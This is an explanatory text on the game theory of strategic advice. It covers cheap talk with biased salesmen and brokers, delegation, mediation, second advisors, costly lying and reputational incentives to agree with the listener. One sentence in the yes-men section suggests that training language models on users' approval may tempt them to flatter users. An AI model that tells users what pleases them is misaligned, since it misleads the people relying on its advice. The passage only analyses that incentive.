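He recommends B only when B is better, so she always accepts a recommendation of B. She must therefore accept a recommendation of A two times in three. This is sensible only if two in three of his recommendations of A are right, which happens if he recommends A in half of the cases where B is better.

Out of 100 customers, he recommends A to 75, of whom 50 buy, and B to 25, who all buy. He earns 50 × $15 + 25 × $10 = $1,000. If the commission were $10 on each camera, he would be honest, sell 100 cameras and earn the same $1,000. The bonus on A gains him nothing because suspicious buyers reject 25 of his recommendations. Sales of A stay at 50, while sales of B fall from 50 to 25.

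If the salesman earns $20 for selling A, he names A every time and the advice is worthless. Above $20, this game has no informative equilibrium. Even a buyer who is certain that B is good earns him only $10, and he can earn more from uninformed buyers who take A half the time. The general theorem does not apply here because it requires a prior that rules out no combination of values, and this game allows only two. It also requires a payoff that changes continuously, and his jumps at the point where the buyer switches cameras. If each camera's value can be anything from 0 to 1 and buyers also have private tastes for each camera, both conditions are met and some comparison is credible again. But Chung and Harbaugh cite a result by Chung that, in a standard model of such tastes, any informative talk hurts the salesman if his incentives are unequal enough.

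The same discounting occurs when values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If A pays the advisor 20 per cent more, there is an equilibrium in which he recommends B only when it is better by at least about 0.2. The buyer then expects a value of 0.61 from A when the advisor recommends A, and 0.73 from B when he recommends B.

### The most that talk can earn

*Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) finds the highest payoff that an advisor with state-independent preferences can get from cheap talk. The result can be pictured with a graph for the salesman whose commissions are $15 on camera A and $10 on camera B. The horizontal axis shows the buyer's belief that A is the good camera, and the vertical axis shows his expected commission. At the left edge, she is sure that B is good and he earns $10. The line slopes down to $5 at the middle, where she switches to A and it jumps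 to $7.50. It then climbs to $15 at the right edge.

The graph has a valley in the middle. Cheap talk lets the advisor fill the valley up to its lower rim, which is $10. The result is the *quasiconcave envelope*, the lowest curve that is nowhere below the graph and has no valleys. If he could commit to a reporting rule, he could reach the *concave envelope*, which has the shape of a string pulled tight over the top of the graph. Here the string runs straight from $10 to $15.

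| Buyer's belief that A is good | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He says nothing | $10 | $7.50 | $7.50 | $10 | $11.25 | $15 |
| Best cheap talk | $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 | $11.25 | $15 |
| Commitment | $10 | $11.25 | $12.50 | $13.33 | $13.75 | $15 |

(At 1/2, the buyer is indifferent between the cameras, and the table is based on her taking A.) The string is higher than the water because a salesman bound by a rule can send messages that earn him different amounts. Without the rule, he would send only the message that earned him the most, so all the messages he uses must earn him the same amount. With even odds, he would like to commit to complete honesty, which would earn him $12.50 per customer, compared with $10 from talk without a rule.

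The working-paper version, *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (2018), explains how the advisor reaches the lower figure. Honest reports would earn him at least $10 every time, but "A" would earn more, so he would overuse it. Adding enough false recommendations of A makes "A" less informative, so that it too earns him only $10. Lipnowski and Ravid describe this as gaining credibility "by degrading self-serving information". They prove that if some reporting rule guarantees the advisor a given payoff after every message, and that payoff is better than silence, this method lets him get it in an equilibrium of the cheap-talk game.

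With only one camera, the graph of the advisor's payoff against the buyer's belief never falls, so talk adds nothing to his payoff. The same is true for the prosecutor, whose payoff is 0 when the judge's belief in guilt is below one half and 1 otherwise. At a belief of 30 per cent, talk leaves his payoff at 0, but commitment raises it to 0.6, or 60 convictions in 100. When a rule binds the advisor only part of the time, *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* finds his best payoff by capping the graph and then drawing the lowest concave curve that lies on or above it. His payoff can drop abruptly as the rule weakens. Koessler, Laclau and Tomala (2025), in *A belief-based approach to signaling*, extend the geometric method to costly signals and to advisors whose preferences depend on the state.

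### Equal commissions and slanted advice

Paying the same commission on everything doesn't guarantee honest recommendations. Suppose both cameras again pay $10, but A is worth 1 to the buyer when it is the good one, and B only 0.8. If she believed every recommendation, "A" would always produce a sale and "B" would do so four times in five, so the salesman would always name A. In the equilibrium that Chung and Harbaugh describe, he names A in a quarter of the cases where B is the good one. This lowers her estimate of a recommended A to 0.8, so both recommendations sell equally often.

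*Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) shows that this can happen even to an advisor who cares about quality. In its model, the agent and the decision-maker place the same value on each project and disagree only about the outside option, which is worth something to the decision-maker and nothing to the agent. In the paper's example, project one is worth 1 or 7 and project two is worth 4 or 6, all with even odds. Project two is better on average, since it is worth 5 and project one is worth 4. But if the agent always recommends the better project, he recommends project one only when it is worth 7. He recommends project two whenever project one is worth 1, and project two is then worth 5 on average.

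If the outside option is worth 5 or less, she can accept either recommendation and the agent can be honest. If the outside option is worth 5.2, she would refuse an honest recommendation of project two, so he has to recommend it less often. When the projects are worth 1 and 4, he recommends project one a third of the time, although both of them would prefer project two. Project two is then worth 5.2 on average when he recommends it, so she is indifferent between it and the outside option, and she accepts it a quarter of the time. She always accepts project one.

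Che and colleagues call this *pandering*. The agent leans towards the project that looks better once he has recommended it. This is often the project that looked better in advance, though not here. A better outside option hurts the decision-maker, whose expected payoff falls from 6 when the option is worth 5 to 5.75 when it is worth 5.2. If the option is worth more than 5.5, the agent would have to pander so much that she would no longer accept project one either, and she ignores him.

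### When the buyer does not know the commissions

In all these cases, the listener knows what the advisor wants and can work out how far to discount each recommendation. Suppose instead that half of all salesmen earn $15 for A and $10 for B, the other half earn $10 for either, and the buyer can't tell them apart. Chung and Harbaugh show that cheap talk then conveys no information in the game where one camera is good and the other worthless.

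Suppose biased salesmen always name A and impartial ones tell the truth. "A" is then right two times in three, and "B" is always right. An impartial salesman sells more by naming B, so he starts to do that even when A is better. If he names B in half the cases where A is better, "B" is right only two times in three, but "A" is right only three times in five, because fewer of the people saying it are honest. He still sells more by naming B, so he shifts further toward it until he names it every time. At that point the buyer learns nothing from either recommendation. If she had known that her salesman was biased, she could have learned something from him.

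Some information reaches the buyer when biased salesmen are in the minority. If a quarter of salesmen are biased, the impartial ones recommend B in a third of the cases where A is better, and a recommendation of either product is right three times in four. If more than half are biased, the buyer can learn something only if the extra commission on A is small enough. With three quarters of them biased, a commission of $15 on A and $10 on B is too large a gap, and the advice is worthless again.

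Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that a credible comparison exists whenever the advisor knows about more separate things than he has possible motives. A salesman who may favour either of two companies can still say something useful if he knows about three products. The dividing line must satisfy one condition for each possible motive, and each extra product adds a direction in which it can be tilted to do so.

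The salesman's complete indifference to the state also matters. If he has a large but finite bias on each product, as in Crawford and Sobel's model, his preferences still depend slightly on the state. Gilat Levy and Ronny Razin found that even small asymmetries in the prior can then rule out informative cheap talk. Chakraborty and Harbaugh reply that his gain from lying shrinks towards zero as the biases grow. Comparisons therefore remain credible if he dislikes lying even slightly, but may not otherwise.

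## What can the listener do to get better advice?

So far the client has taken her broker's incentives as given and allowed for them. She could also change how his advice reaches her, consult someone else, or let him make the decision. To compare these remedies, we return to the broker who wants her to invest a little too much, with a uniform prior and squared losses. The table gives her expected loss without advice, in the best partition equilibrium (where he sends one message), and under three other arrangements.

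| Arrangement | b = 0.04 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She decides without advice | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| He sends one message | 0.0132 | 0.0308 | 0.0608 | 0.0833 |
| He speaks through the best possible mediator | 0.0128 | 0.0300 | 0.0533 | 0.0700 |
| He decides | 0.0016 | 0.0100 | 0.0400 | 0.0900 |
| He decides, up to a limit | 0.0015 | 0.0087 | 0.0293 | 0.0540 |

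The last three rows follow from formulas or rules in Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, or from simple arithmetic.

### Letting the advisor decide

Whenever a broker could tell his client anything useful, she does better by letting him decide how much to invest. He always invests b too much, so she loses b². If he only advises her, then in a partition equilibrium with N cells she loses b²(N² − 1)/3 from the unequal lengths of the cells alone, which is at least b² when N is 2 or more.

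Talk becomes useless at a bias of 0.25, but delegation still beats deciding without information until the bias b reaches about 0.289, where b² = 1/12. Beyond that, the advisor's bias hurts the listener more than her lack of information does. Kartik cites Wouter Dessein's more general result that a decision-maker prefers cheap talk to unrestricted delegation only if the conflict of interest is large enough.

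She can improve on full delegation by setting a limit. Goltsman and colleagues show that her best binding rule lets the advisor choose any action up to 1 − b. With a bias of 0.04, the broker may invest up to 96 per cent of her savings. He invests the share he prefers in every state up to 0.92, and in higher states he invests 0.96, which is the average of those states. The limit matters more when the bias is large. At 0.3, she limits him to 70 per cent and loses 0.054, compared with 0.09 under full delegation. At 0.5, the limit is 50 per cent, which is what she would invest without him, so his advice no longer affects the outcome.

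Delegation works only if the listener can't take the decision back. When the broker invests 0.54, he reveals that the state is 0.50, and she would then like to withdraw 0.04. If she can do that, he will expect it, and his choice of investment becomes just another message. Goltsman and colleagues call this arrangement arbitration, because courts enforce an arbitrator's decision even if one party later objects.

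### Why an unreliable messenger can help

A listener who can't commit in advance to how she will act on the advice could ask a neutral mediator to hear the advisor's report and recommend an action, which she remains free to reject. Goltsman and colleagues prove that no mediator can bring her expected loss below b(1 − b)/3, for biases b up to 0.5. The mediator has to add noise to be useful, because the advisor could pass on a report or leave out details himself.

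Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, trace this idea to an example by Roger Myerson, in which a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time makes communication possible where a reliable messenger would not. Similarly, at a bias of 0.3, the broker can tell the client nothing useful face to face. But if he can write her one letter, and the post loses 13.5 per cent of letters, there is an equilibrium in which he writes only if the state is above 0.133.

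If a letter arrives, she knows that the state is above 0.133 and invests 0.567. If nothing arrives, she can't tell whether he chose not to write or the letter was lost, so she invests 0.30, which is the amount he wants in state 0. In state 0.133 he wants 0.433, which is halfway between the two investments, so he is indifferent between them. Her expected loss is 0.07, down from 0.0833, even though some letters never reach her.

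This would not work if the post were reliable. If she received no letter, she would know that the state was below 0.133 and would invest only 0.067. The broker would then prefer to write in any state above 0.017. Silence would therefore indicate an even lower state, so he would write in lower states too, until he always wrote. Noise prevents this by making silence less harmful to him.

At a bias of 0.04, the best amount of noise is tiny. The mediator replaces one report in 576 with the recommendation meant for the lowest cell. The boundaries between cells move from 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51 to 0.04, 0.20 and 0.52, which makes the cells slightly more even. If the listener could have these cells without noise, her loss would fall from 0.0132 to 0.0123. The replaced reports, and her adjustment for them, add back about 0.0005.

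The best amount of noise gives the advisor exactly the action he wants in state 0. For some biases he already gets it without any noise. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, compare cheap talk with mediation and find them equally good at biases of 1/(2j²) for each positive whole number j (1/2, 1/8, 1/18, 1/32 and so on). Between these points a mediator helps, but not by much when the bias is small. He reduces the loss by about 3 per cent at a bias of 0.04 and about 12 per cent at 0.2.

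Goltsman and colleagues show that, for biases up to 1/8, a two-round conversation devised by Krishna and Morgan works as well as using the mediator. With a bias of 0.04, the broker begins by saying whether the state is above 0.32. At the same moment, he and the client each name a number from 1 to 1,000. If the last three digits of the sum are below 214, the conversation ends. Neither can influence the odds of this as long as the other chooses at random.

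If the broker has said that the state is below 0.32, the result of this lottery doesn't matter. He then says whether the state is above 0.08, and she invests 0.04 or 0.20. If he has said that the state is above 0.32, he can continue only if the lottery allows it. If it does, he says whether the state is above 0.58, and she invests 0.45 or 0.79. Otherwise the conversation ends and she invests 0.66. A broker who sees 0.30 would exaggerate if he could count on 0.45, but the risk of getting 0.66 deters him. Her expected loss is 0.0128, the same as with the best mediator.

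All these schemes work only if the odds are right and both parties know them. The letter scheme also fails if the broker can find out that his letter went astray and send another.

### Asking a second advisor

Suppose two brokers have studied the same fund, and both want their client to invest more than she should. She asks each separately how much to invest, and invests nothing if their answers differ. If one broker tells the truth, the other can't gain by lying, so both telling the truth is an equilibrium, however large their biases are. The client doesn't have to commit in advance to carrying out this threat. The answers always match in equilibrium, so Bayes' rule doesn't restrict what she believes if they differ, and she may conclude that the best amount to invest is zero.

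The scheme is useless if the brokers make even small errors when they study the fund. They would then often report figures such as 0.50 and 0.51, and she would be foolish to respond by investing nothing. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, attributes this objection to Marco Battaglini and turns it into a general test. An equilibrium passes if everyone's strategy remains nearly optimal when the advisors observe the state with small errors of many possible kinds.

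Apart from special cases, the equilibria that pass look like those with a single advisor. The advisors' messages together reveal which interval contains the state, and only one advisor changes his message at each boundary. If two advisors had to change messages at the same boundary, slightly different readings of the state could put them on different sides of it. Full revelation never passes, even if the range of possible states is very large compared with the biases.

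A second broker with the same bias therefore adds little. At a boundary where a broker with an upward bias of 0.04 changes his message, the upper cell must be 0.16 longer than the lower one, as before. If both brokers have this bias, that is true at every boundary, whichever broker changes his message there, so the client still gets at most four cells and loses 0.0132. A second broker with a larger upward bias would make the cells grow even faster, so she may as well ignore him.

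An advisor with the opposite bias is much more useful, because at his boundaries the upper cell is shorter. Suppose one advisor wants her to invest 0.04 too much and the other 0.04 too little. She asks the first only whether the state is above 0.28, and the second only whether it is above 0.72. She then invests 0.14, 0.50 or 0.86. If their answers contradict each other, she invests 0.50. At 0.28, the first advisor wants 0.32, which is halfway between 0.14 and 0.50. At 0.72, the second wants 0.68, which is halfway between 0.50 and 0.86. Both therefore answer truthfully. Her expected loss is 0.0108, so two yes-or-no answers from opposed advisors are better than the most detailed report one of them could credibly give. With more boundaries, alternating between the two advisors, her loss can fall to about 0.0022, close to what she would lose under delegation.

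Lu finds that when the range of possible states is large, a listener choosing two advisors does best with the one who has the smallest upward bias and the one who has the smallest downward bias. Consulting more people usually adds little. Krishna and Morgan also find that advisors with opposite biases are preferable when the second hears what the first has said.

A listener with two advisors may even be able to learn everything they know if the decision has two dimensions, as Battaglini showed in 2002. Suppose a client has to choose how much to put into each of two funds. One broker earns commission only on the first fund, and the other only on the second. She can ask each broker about the fund on which he earns nothing. He then can't influence how much she puts into the fund that pays him, and he shares her interests on the fund she asks him about. More generally, if two advisors are biased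 in different directions, each can report on the part of the decision where his interests don't conflict with the listener's.

Small errors are less of a problem here, because she doesn't need to compare two reports about the same thing. But the brokers may give reports that can't both be true. For example, one might report 0.7 and the other 0.6 when the right shares of her savings can't add up to more than 1. She then has to guess who is wrong, and a broker may be able to exploit her guess. Lu cites work by Attila Ambrus and Satoru Takahashi in which a mild requirement on her beliefs after such reports rules out full revelation for some shapes of the set of possible states.

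### When advisors compete for the listener

Competition might also discipline advisors when the listener consults only one of them. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) model companies that offer AI systems to users making decisions. A drug manufacturer, for example, might offer doctors a system that helps them choose treatments. Each company first fixes a rule for how its system will respond in a conversation. Each user then picks one system, talks to it and decides what to do.

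The model therefore assumes that advisors can commit in advance, as the prosecutor did when he fixed his investigation, so it does not show that competition makes cheap talk honest. Collina and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that training a system takes a lot of time and money, and that users can meanwhile experiment to find out how helpful the system is. This defence is weaker if a company can quietly change its system after users have chosen it.

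To see how competition can work, suppose two drug manufacturers each offer a doctor an advice system. Both want her to treat her patients well, but one also gains when she prescribes drug A, and the other loses the same amount. The average of the two companies' payoffs is then the doctor's own payoff. If both systems served her badly, a fully helpful one would raise her payoff, and so the average, which means at least one company's payoff would rise too. That company would gain by offering the helpful system and attracting her away from the other.

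With many users, the result depends on whether companies can give each user a separate rule. If they can, two conditions ensure that each user does almost as well in every equilibrium as she would with a perfectly aligned system that knew only what all the companies know. The first is that each company's payoff is roughly a sum of separate parts, one for each user. The second is that each user's payoff is roughly a weighted sum of the companies' parts for her, with no negative weights. If each company has to offer everyone the same system, these conditions aren't enough. A company may withhold a fact that other users need because one user would act on it in a way the company dislikes. Collina and colleagues construct such an equilibrium, in which the systems reveal essentially nothing useful.

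They also tested their conditions on opinion-survey questions, with demographic groups as the users and existing language models as the providers. Non-negative combinations of the models' utilities came close to most groups' utilities, and adding more models brought them closer. This suggests that the models' opinions are varied enough for the condition to hold, but the test didn't measure what the models' makers gain from users' decisions.

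### Making exaggeration expensive

A listener may also be able to discourage lying, for example by auditing some of the advisor's reports and punishing false ones. Even without audits, the advisor may be reluctant to lie because falsifying figures takes time or because he dislikes lying. Kartik's model adds deterrents like these to cheap talk. In the equilibria he studies, almost every advisor exaggerates, and the listener knows by how much.

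For an illustration with a bias of 0.04, suppose that a claim that differs from the truth by d costs the broker d², on the same scale as his other losses. In most states he then exaggerates by 0.04. When he sees 0.50 he claims 0.54, and the client subtracts 0.04 and invests 0.50. His alternatives are all worse:

| His claim when the state is 0.50 | She invests | Loss from her investment | Cost of the lie | Total |
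|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.0064 | 0 | 0.0064 |
| 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 0.0032 |
| 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.0009 | 0.0025 | 0.0034 |

The advisor exaggerates even though the listener isn't deceived, because she would discount an honest claim too, and that would hurt him. Unlike in cheap talk, each further exaggeration hurts him more than the last, so he limits how much he exaggerates.

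This can't continue up to the highest states, because no claim can exceed 1. A broker who sees 0.99, for example, can't claim 1.03. In this example, he claims 1 whenever the state is above about 0.945, and she then invests about 0.97. Below that, she learns the exact state. Her expected loss is only about 0.00001, far less than under delegation. The broker also benefits, because his expected loss is about 0.003, including what he loses by lying, compared with 0.0148 in the best equilibrium of cheap talk.

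Kartik shows that as lying gets easier, claims become more inflated and more of the high states share the top claims. At least in his main example, talk can be better than delegation whatever the size of the bias, provided lying isn't too easy. This reverses the earlier result for talk where nothing discourages lying, so a listener deciding whether to delegate should first ask how easily the advisor can manipulate his report.

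A listener often can't see what counts as the truth for the advisor. A financial analyst, for example, may have to justify a price target with a valuation model that only he can see. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu 2026) studies reports that carry a penalty for departing from such a private reference point, which differs from one advisor to another. If there is no upper limit on reports, even a very small penalty can bring communication close to full revelation. Advisors exaggerate so much that their reports for different states lie far apart, and the differences between their private reference points hardly matter. But the penalties for exaggerating can leave an advisor worse off than if he had conveyed nothing. When interests are already closely aligned, both parties are better off with cheap talk alone than with cheap talk and these reports together.

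### Knowing more without hearing less

A listener who does some research of her own can end up knowing less than before, because her research can make the advisor's advice much worse. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) gives an example in which the state is 0, 1/2 or 1 with equal odds and the advisor's bias is 1/3. If the listener has no information of her own, the advisor can credibly tell her whether the state is 0. She responds with 0 if he says it is and 3/4 if he says it isn't. In state 0 he wants 1/3, which is closer to 0 than to 3/4, so he tells the truth. Her expected loss is 1/24, or 0.042.

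Now suppose she also gets a signal that is correct 70 per cent of the time and never confuses 0 with 1. If the state is 0 and the advisor says that it isn't, her signal usually reads 0, so she rules out 1 and chooses 1/2. Otherwise it reads 1/2, and she chooses 0.65. Both actions are closer than 3/4 to the 1/3 that he wants, so the signal reduces his expected loss from lying. That loss is now 0.050, compared with 0.111 from telling the truth, so he prefers to lie.

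The advisor therefore can't credibly tell the listener anything, and she has only her own signal. Her expected loss rises to 0.071, about 70 per cent more than with his advice alone. Her signal would still be worth having if he didn't know about it, because he would then keep reporting as before.

Moreno de Barreda identifies two opposing effects of a listener having her own signal about the truth. The listener relies more on her signal when the advisor's message is vague, and the signal pulls her action towards the truth. An exaggerated claim is therefore less likely to move her too far, which makes exaggeration more attractive. But her signal also makes her response to a vague message harder to predict, so an advisor who dislikes risk will want to be more precise. In Moreno de Barreda's two continuous models, with uniform and normal signals, the first effect is stronger, and more accurate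 signals reduce communication. In a related model by Ernest Lai, where the listener knows only whether the state is above or below a certain point, she benefits overall from what she knows even though the advisor tells her less.

A second advisor poses no such danger in the models Moreno de Barreda compares, because there is always an equilibrium in which the listener ignores him. But she can't rationally ignore a signal she has already seen. Random errors from an unreliable post can improve advice because they are unrelated to the state, whereas her signal corrects the advisor's exaggerations, which makes exaggerating less risky for him.

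Public information can also affect advice by changing the conflict of interest. In Jain and Roy's example, a firm's headquarters asks a regional manager about local conditions before it decides how much capacity to build. The manager wants more capacity than headquarters does, and the gap is larger when demand is strong. An encouraging public forecast therefore increases her bias and makes her account of local conditions less credible, even though the forecast contains no information about those conditions.

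In Jain and Roy's main numerical case, the manager's bias is about 0.025 if demand is weak and 0.26 if it is strong, with an average of 0.08. If headquarters publishes an exact forecast, the manager can distinguish five levels of local conditions when demand is weak and none when it is strong. The best forecast is deliberately vague. One version gives her an expected bias of about 0.027, which allows four levels, and the other gives her about 0.146, which allows two. Headquarters' total loss from imperfect advice and uncertainty about demand is 0.0243 with the vague forecast, 0.0259 with the exact one and 0.0273 with none.

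Headquarters can keep the raw data for its own decision and publish only the coarser forecast. The manager's incentives depend on the bias she expects after reading what is public, so her advice improves and headquarters loses no accuracy about demand. This works where the client's research failed because the data concern demand, which the manager knows nothing about. Headquarters therefore can't use them to correct what she says about local conditions.

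## What happens when the advisor wants to be well thought of?

All the advisors so far wanted the listener to act in a certain way. Many advisors care more about what she thinks of them, because her opinion determines whether they are promoted, hired again or listened to. Economists call cheap talk with this motive *reputational cheap talk*. Such an advisor may not care what the listener does, so he has no bias in the earlier sense, but he may still be unable to tell her anything she can believe.

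### Paying people to agree

A manager wants to know whether a new product will sell. At first she thinks the chance is 50 per cent. She then forms her own view, which is right 70 per cent of the time. She also asks an employee to research the question. If he does the work, his finding is right 80 per cent of the time, and his errors are unrelated to hers. She can't observe how hard he worked, so she pays him a bonus if his report matches her view.

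The bonus works as long as the advisor doesn't know what the manager thinks. If he does the research and reports it honestly, he matches her view 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if he guesses. But suppose he hears a rumour about her view, and such rumours are right three times in four. When the rumour contradicts his finding, it has a 65 per cent chance of being right about her view, so he reports the rumoured view. He would also report it if it agreed with his finding, so he may as well skip the research. The manager then pays for an unreliable report of her own opinion, and that report is right about the product only 60 per cent of the time.

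Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers have this incentive to conform whenever firms evaluate them subjectively. The incentive arises because firms need to motivate workers, and the pay that motivates research also motivates agreement. A firm may therefore do better without incentive pay, accepting less effort in return for honest reports. Prendergast also expects decisions to be more centralised in firms where people conform.

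Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, consider firms whose supervisors favour some workers over others. Firms can monitor the supervisors' decisions directly, but this can turn the supervisors into yes-men too. Firms may prefer to allocate rewards by bureaucratic rules, or to attach wages to jobs, even though everyone can see afterwards that the rules sometimes reward the wrong person. Anyone whose pay or training depends on the approval of the person he advises is similarly tempted to agree with that person, and developers may create something like this temptation when they train language models on users' approval.

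### Why agreement looks like ability

An advisor may have a reason to agree with a client even if nobody pays him to. Suppose a client wants to know which of two funds, A or B, will do better, and she and her advisor both start with a probability of 0.6 for A. The advisor is equally likely to be able or a coin-flipper. Research by an able advisor always identifies the better fund, while a coin-flipper's research is right half the time. He doesn't know which he is, and he cares only how likely she thinks it is that he is able.

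Suppose she takes all reports as honest. Out of 200 such advisors, 100 are able, and they name A 60 times and B 40 times. The 100 coin-flippers name each fund 50 times. She hears "A" from 110 advisors, 60 of whom are able, and "B" from 90, of whom 40 are able:

after "A", the chance that he is able is 60/110 = 0.545;

after "B", it is 40/90 = 0.444.

She is right to think better of an advisor who says "A". A is more likely to be the better fund, and able advisors are right more often, so they name A more often. But if she never finds out which fund did better, an advisor whose research points to B gains 0.101 by saying "A". Every advisor then says "A", and she learns nothing from the report. Partial honesty doesn't work either, because whenever reports depend at all on the research, an advisor who says "A" looks more able than one who says "B". The only equilibrium is therefore babbling,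 in which reports are unrelated to the research.

This leaves the client worse off. Honest reports would be right 75 per cent of the time, but without them she will choose A and be right 60 per cent of the time. The advisor doesn't gain either. Under honest reporting his reputation would average 0.55 × 0.545 + 0.45 × 0.444 = 0.5, the same as when nobody believes him.

### How often the truth has to come out

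Now suppose that with probability r the client later learns which fund did better. If the advisor was right, her estimate of the chance that he is able rises to 2/3, because able advisors are always right and coin-flippers are right half the time. If he was wrong, she knows that he is a coin-flipper.

An advisor whose research points to B has to weigh it against the prior. B is better and his research says so with probability 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. A is better and his research wrongly says B with probability 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. He therefore believes in B two to one. If the truth comes out, he can expect a reputation of 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.444 from saying "B" and 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.222 from saying "A". Honesty is then worth 0.222 more to him, whereas if the truth stays hidden it costs him 0.101. He is honest if

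0.222 × r ≥ 0.101 × (1 − r), which gives r ≥ 0.3125.

An advisor whose research points to A has no reason to lie in either case. So the client can get honest advice if she will learn the truth at least about a third of the time. If she learns it less often, there is again no informative equilibrium.

The more lopsided the prior, the more often the truth has to come out:

| Prior probability of A | Smallest r that makes honesty possible |
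|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 0.60 | 0.31 |
| 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 0.75 | 1 |

If the prior is above 0.75, honesty is impossible even when exposure is certain. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) gives the general rule for an evaluator who always learns the truth. If E is the advisor's average ability, on a scale from 0 (no better than a coin flip) to 1 (always right), honesty requires a prior between (1 − E)/2 and (1 + E)/2. Here E is 0.5, so the limits are 0.25 and 0.75. Only babbling is possible outside those limits, while babbling and a partly honest equilibrium are both possible alongside honesty within them. In the partly honest equilibrium, with a prior of 0.6 and certain exposure, an advisor whose research points to B names B 57 per cent of the time and A otherwise.

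Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro used the same reasoning in 2006 to explain slanted news. Readers who can't check a story think better of a newspaper that confirms what they expected, so a newspaper that wants a reputation for accuracy slants its reports towards its readers' beliefs. It slants them less if readers are likely to learn the truth from another source.

It also helps if the advisor knows how good he is. Suppose the prior for A is 0.8 and the truth always becomes known later. If advisors know whether they are able or coin-flippers, there is an equilibrium in which the able report what they see and the coin-flippers always say "A". A coin-flipper who said "B" would be taken for able if he were right, but he would be right only one time in five. He does better by saying "A", which is right four times in five and then leaves him with a reputation of 0.5. Since only able advisors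 say "B", the client can rely on it completely. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples, some informative equilibrium always exists when advisors know their own ability.

Competition, on the other hand, does not change an advisor's incentives in their model, even if he wants to look better than his rivals, as long as the advisors' errors are independent. If the advisors speak one after another, the client may stop learning early. With a prior of 0.6 and certain exposure after the decision, the first advisor can be honest. If he says "A", the probability of A rises to 0.82, which is above the limit, so no later advisor can tell her anything. If he says "B", it falls to 0.33 and the second advisor can still be honest. Another "B" lowers it to 0.14, where learning stops, and an "A" returns it to 0.6. However many advisors she consults, she ends up at 0.82 or 0.14 and chooses the wrong fund about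 17 per cent of the time, whereas a hundred honest reports would make a mistake very unlikely. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) describe this pattern in *Professional Advice*, where experts who speak in sequence eventually stop being informative before anyone is certain.

### Agreeing because it is evidence, and agreeing because it pleases

An advisor who repeats what his client already believes may be sincere. If the prior for A is 0.8 and his research points to B, the odds are still 4 to 3 in favour of A, and an honest advisor asked which fund he would pick should say "A". If the prior is 0.6, the same research makes the odds 2 to 1 in favour of B, and an advisor who still says "A" is telling his client something he believes is false. She hears the same answer in both cases, so she can't tell them apart from his answer alone.

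The difference shows up when her belief is not based on evidence. Suppose the advisor knows that the two funds are equally good bets, and the client leans towards A at 0.6 because of a dream. Her leaning should have no effect on his opinion, and after research that points to B he puts the probability of B at 0.75. But she will still think better of him if he says "A", by the same 0.101. He is surer that B is right, so he has more to lose from exposure, and he is honest if the truth comes out at least 23 per cent of the time. If it comes out less often than that, he says "A" to please her. One can therefore test for pleasing by changing what the listener believes while leaving the advisor's evidence as it was, because a sincere opinion should not change.

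Even an honest forecast that leans toward the consensus can mislead a listener who counts the same evidence twice. Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2 per cent, an analyst's own research indicates 6 per cent, and the two figures deserve equal weight. His best forecast is 4 per cent. If his client knows that this is his forecast, she can use it as it is. But if she takes it to be his raw finding, she will average it with the 2 per cent she started from and arrive at 3 per cent.

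An analyst who wants to look able has a reason to encourage this. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that if the evaluator takes every report as an honest finding, the analyst is better off claiming a finding nearer to what the evaluator expects. A finding close to the eventual truth makes him look accurate, and an extreme one looks like noise. When all the distributions are normal, he does best to report his own best forecast as his finding, which here is 4.

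Evaluators who understand this will not take his figures literally. With a continuous range of findings, full honesty is impossible except in special cases, such as when nobody has any prior information. Crawford and Sobel reached a similar conclusion by assuming that the two parties want different actions, but here the result comes from what a report reveals about ability. The version with normal distributions always has an equilibrium in which the analyst says only whether his finding is above or below the expected figure. This gives the client about 64 per cent of the benefit she would get from the finding itself. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen 1999), an early version of the paper on sequential experts, presents a model in which no equilibrium allows more than two messages, so the expert can convey the direction of his information but not its strength.

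A client will get better answers if she is known to ask only when she is unsure, because advisors can be honest about questions whose answer is in doubt. Catonini and Stepanov (2019), in *Reputation and Information Aggregation*, study a decision-maker who has some information and a reputation of her own. She won't ask for advice at all if she worries too much about looking competent, but if she worries too little, she asks regardless of what she already knows, and her advisors become less truthful.

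In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the basic mechanism in a laboratory. As the theory predicts, people reported more truthfully when the state was more uncertain, but their behaviour departed from the theory in two respects.

### Honest advisors who don't want to look biased

A broker may be confident of his ability and worry instead that his client will think he is just trying to sell her something. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) showed that this worry can make an honest advisor lie, even if he wants exactly what his client wants. One of its examples is a Cold War foreign-policy analyst who favours better relations with Cuba but doesn't want people to think he is soft on communism.

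For a numerical illustration, suppose a fund is equally likely to do well or badly, and a broker's research is right 75 per cent of the time. Half of all brokers are unbiased and share the client's interests. The other half always want her to invest as much as possible. She invests a share of her savings equal to the probability that the fund will do well. Suppose that the unbiased brokers report honestly and the biased ones always say "buy". She then invests 0.58 after "buy" and 0.25 after "avoid". Once she has seen how the fund does, she revises her opinion of the broker:

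| What happened | Chance that the broker is unbiased |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 |
| He said "buy" and the fund did well | 0.43 |
| He said "buy" and the fund did badly | 0.20 |
| He said "avoid", whatever the fund did | 1.00 |

Saying "buy" damages a broker's reputation even when he turns out to be right, because he may be someone who always says "buy".

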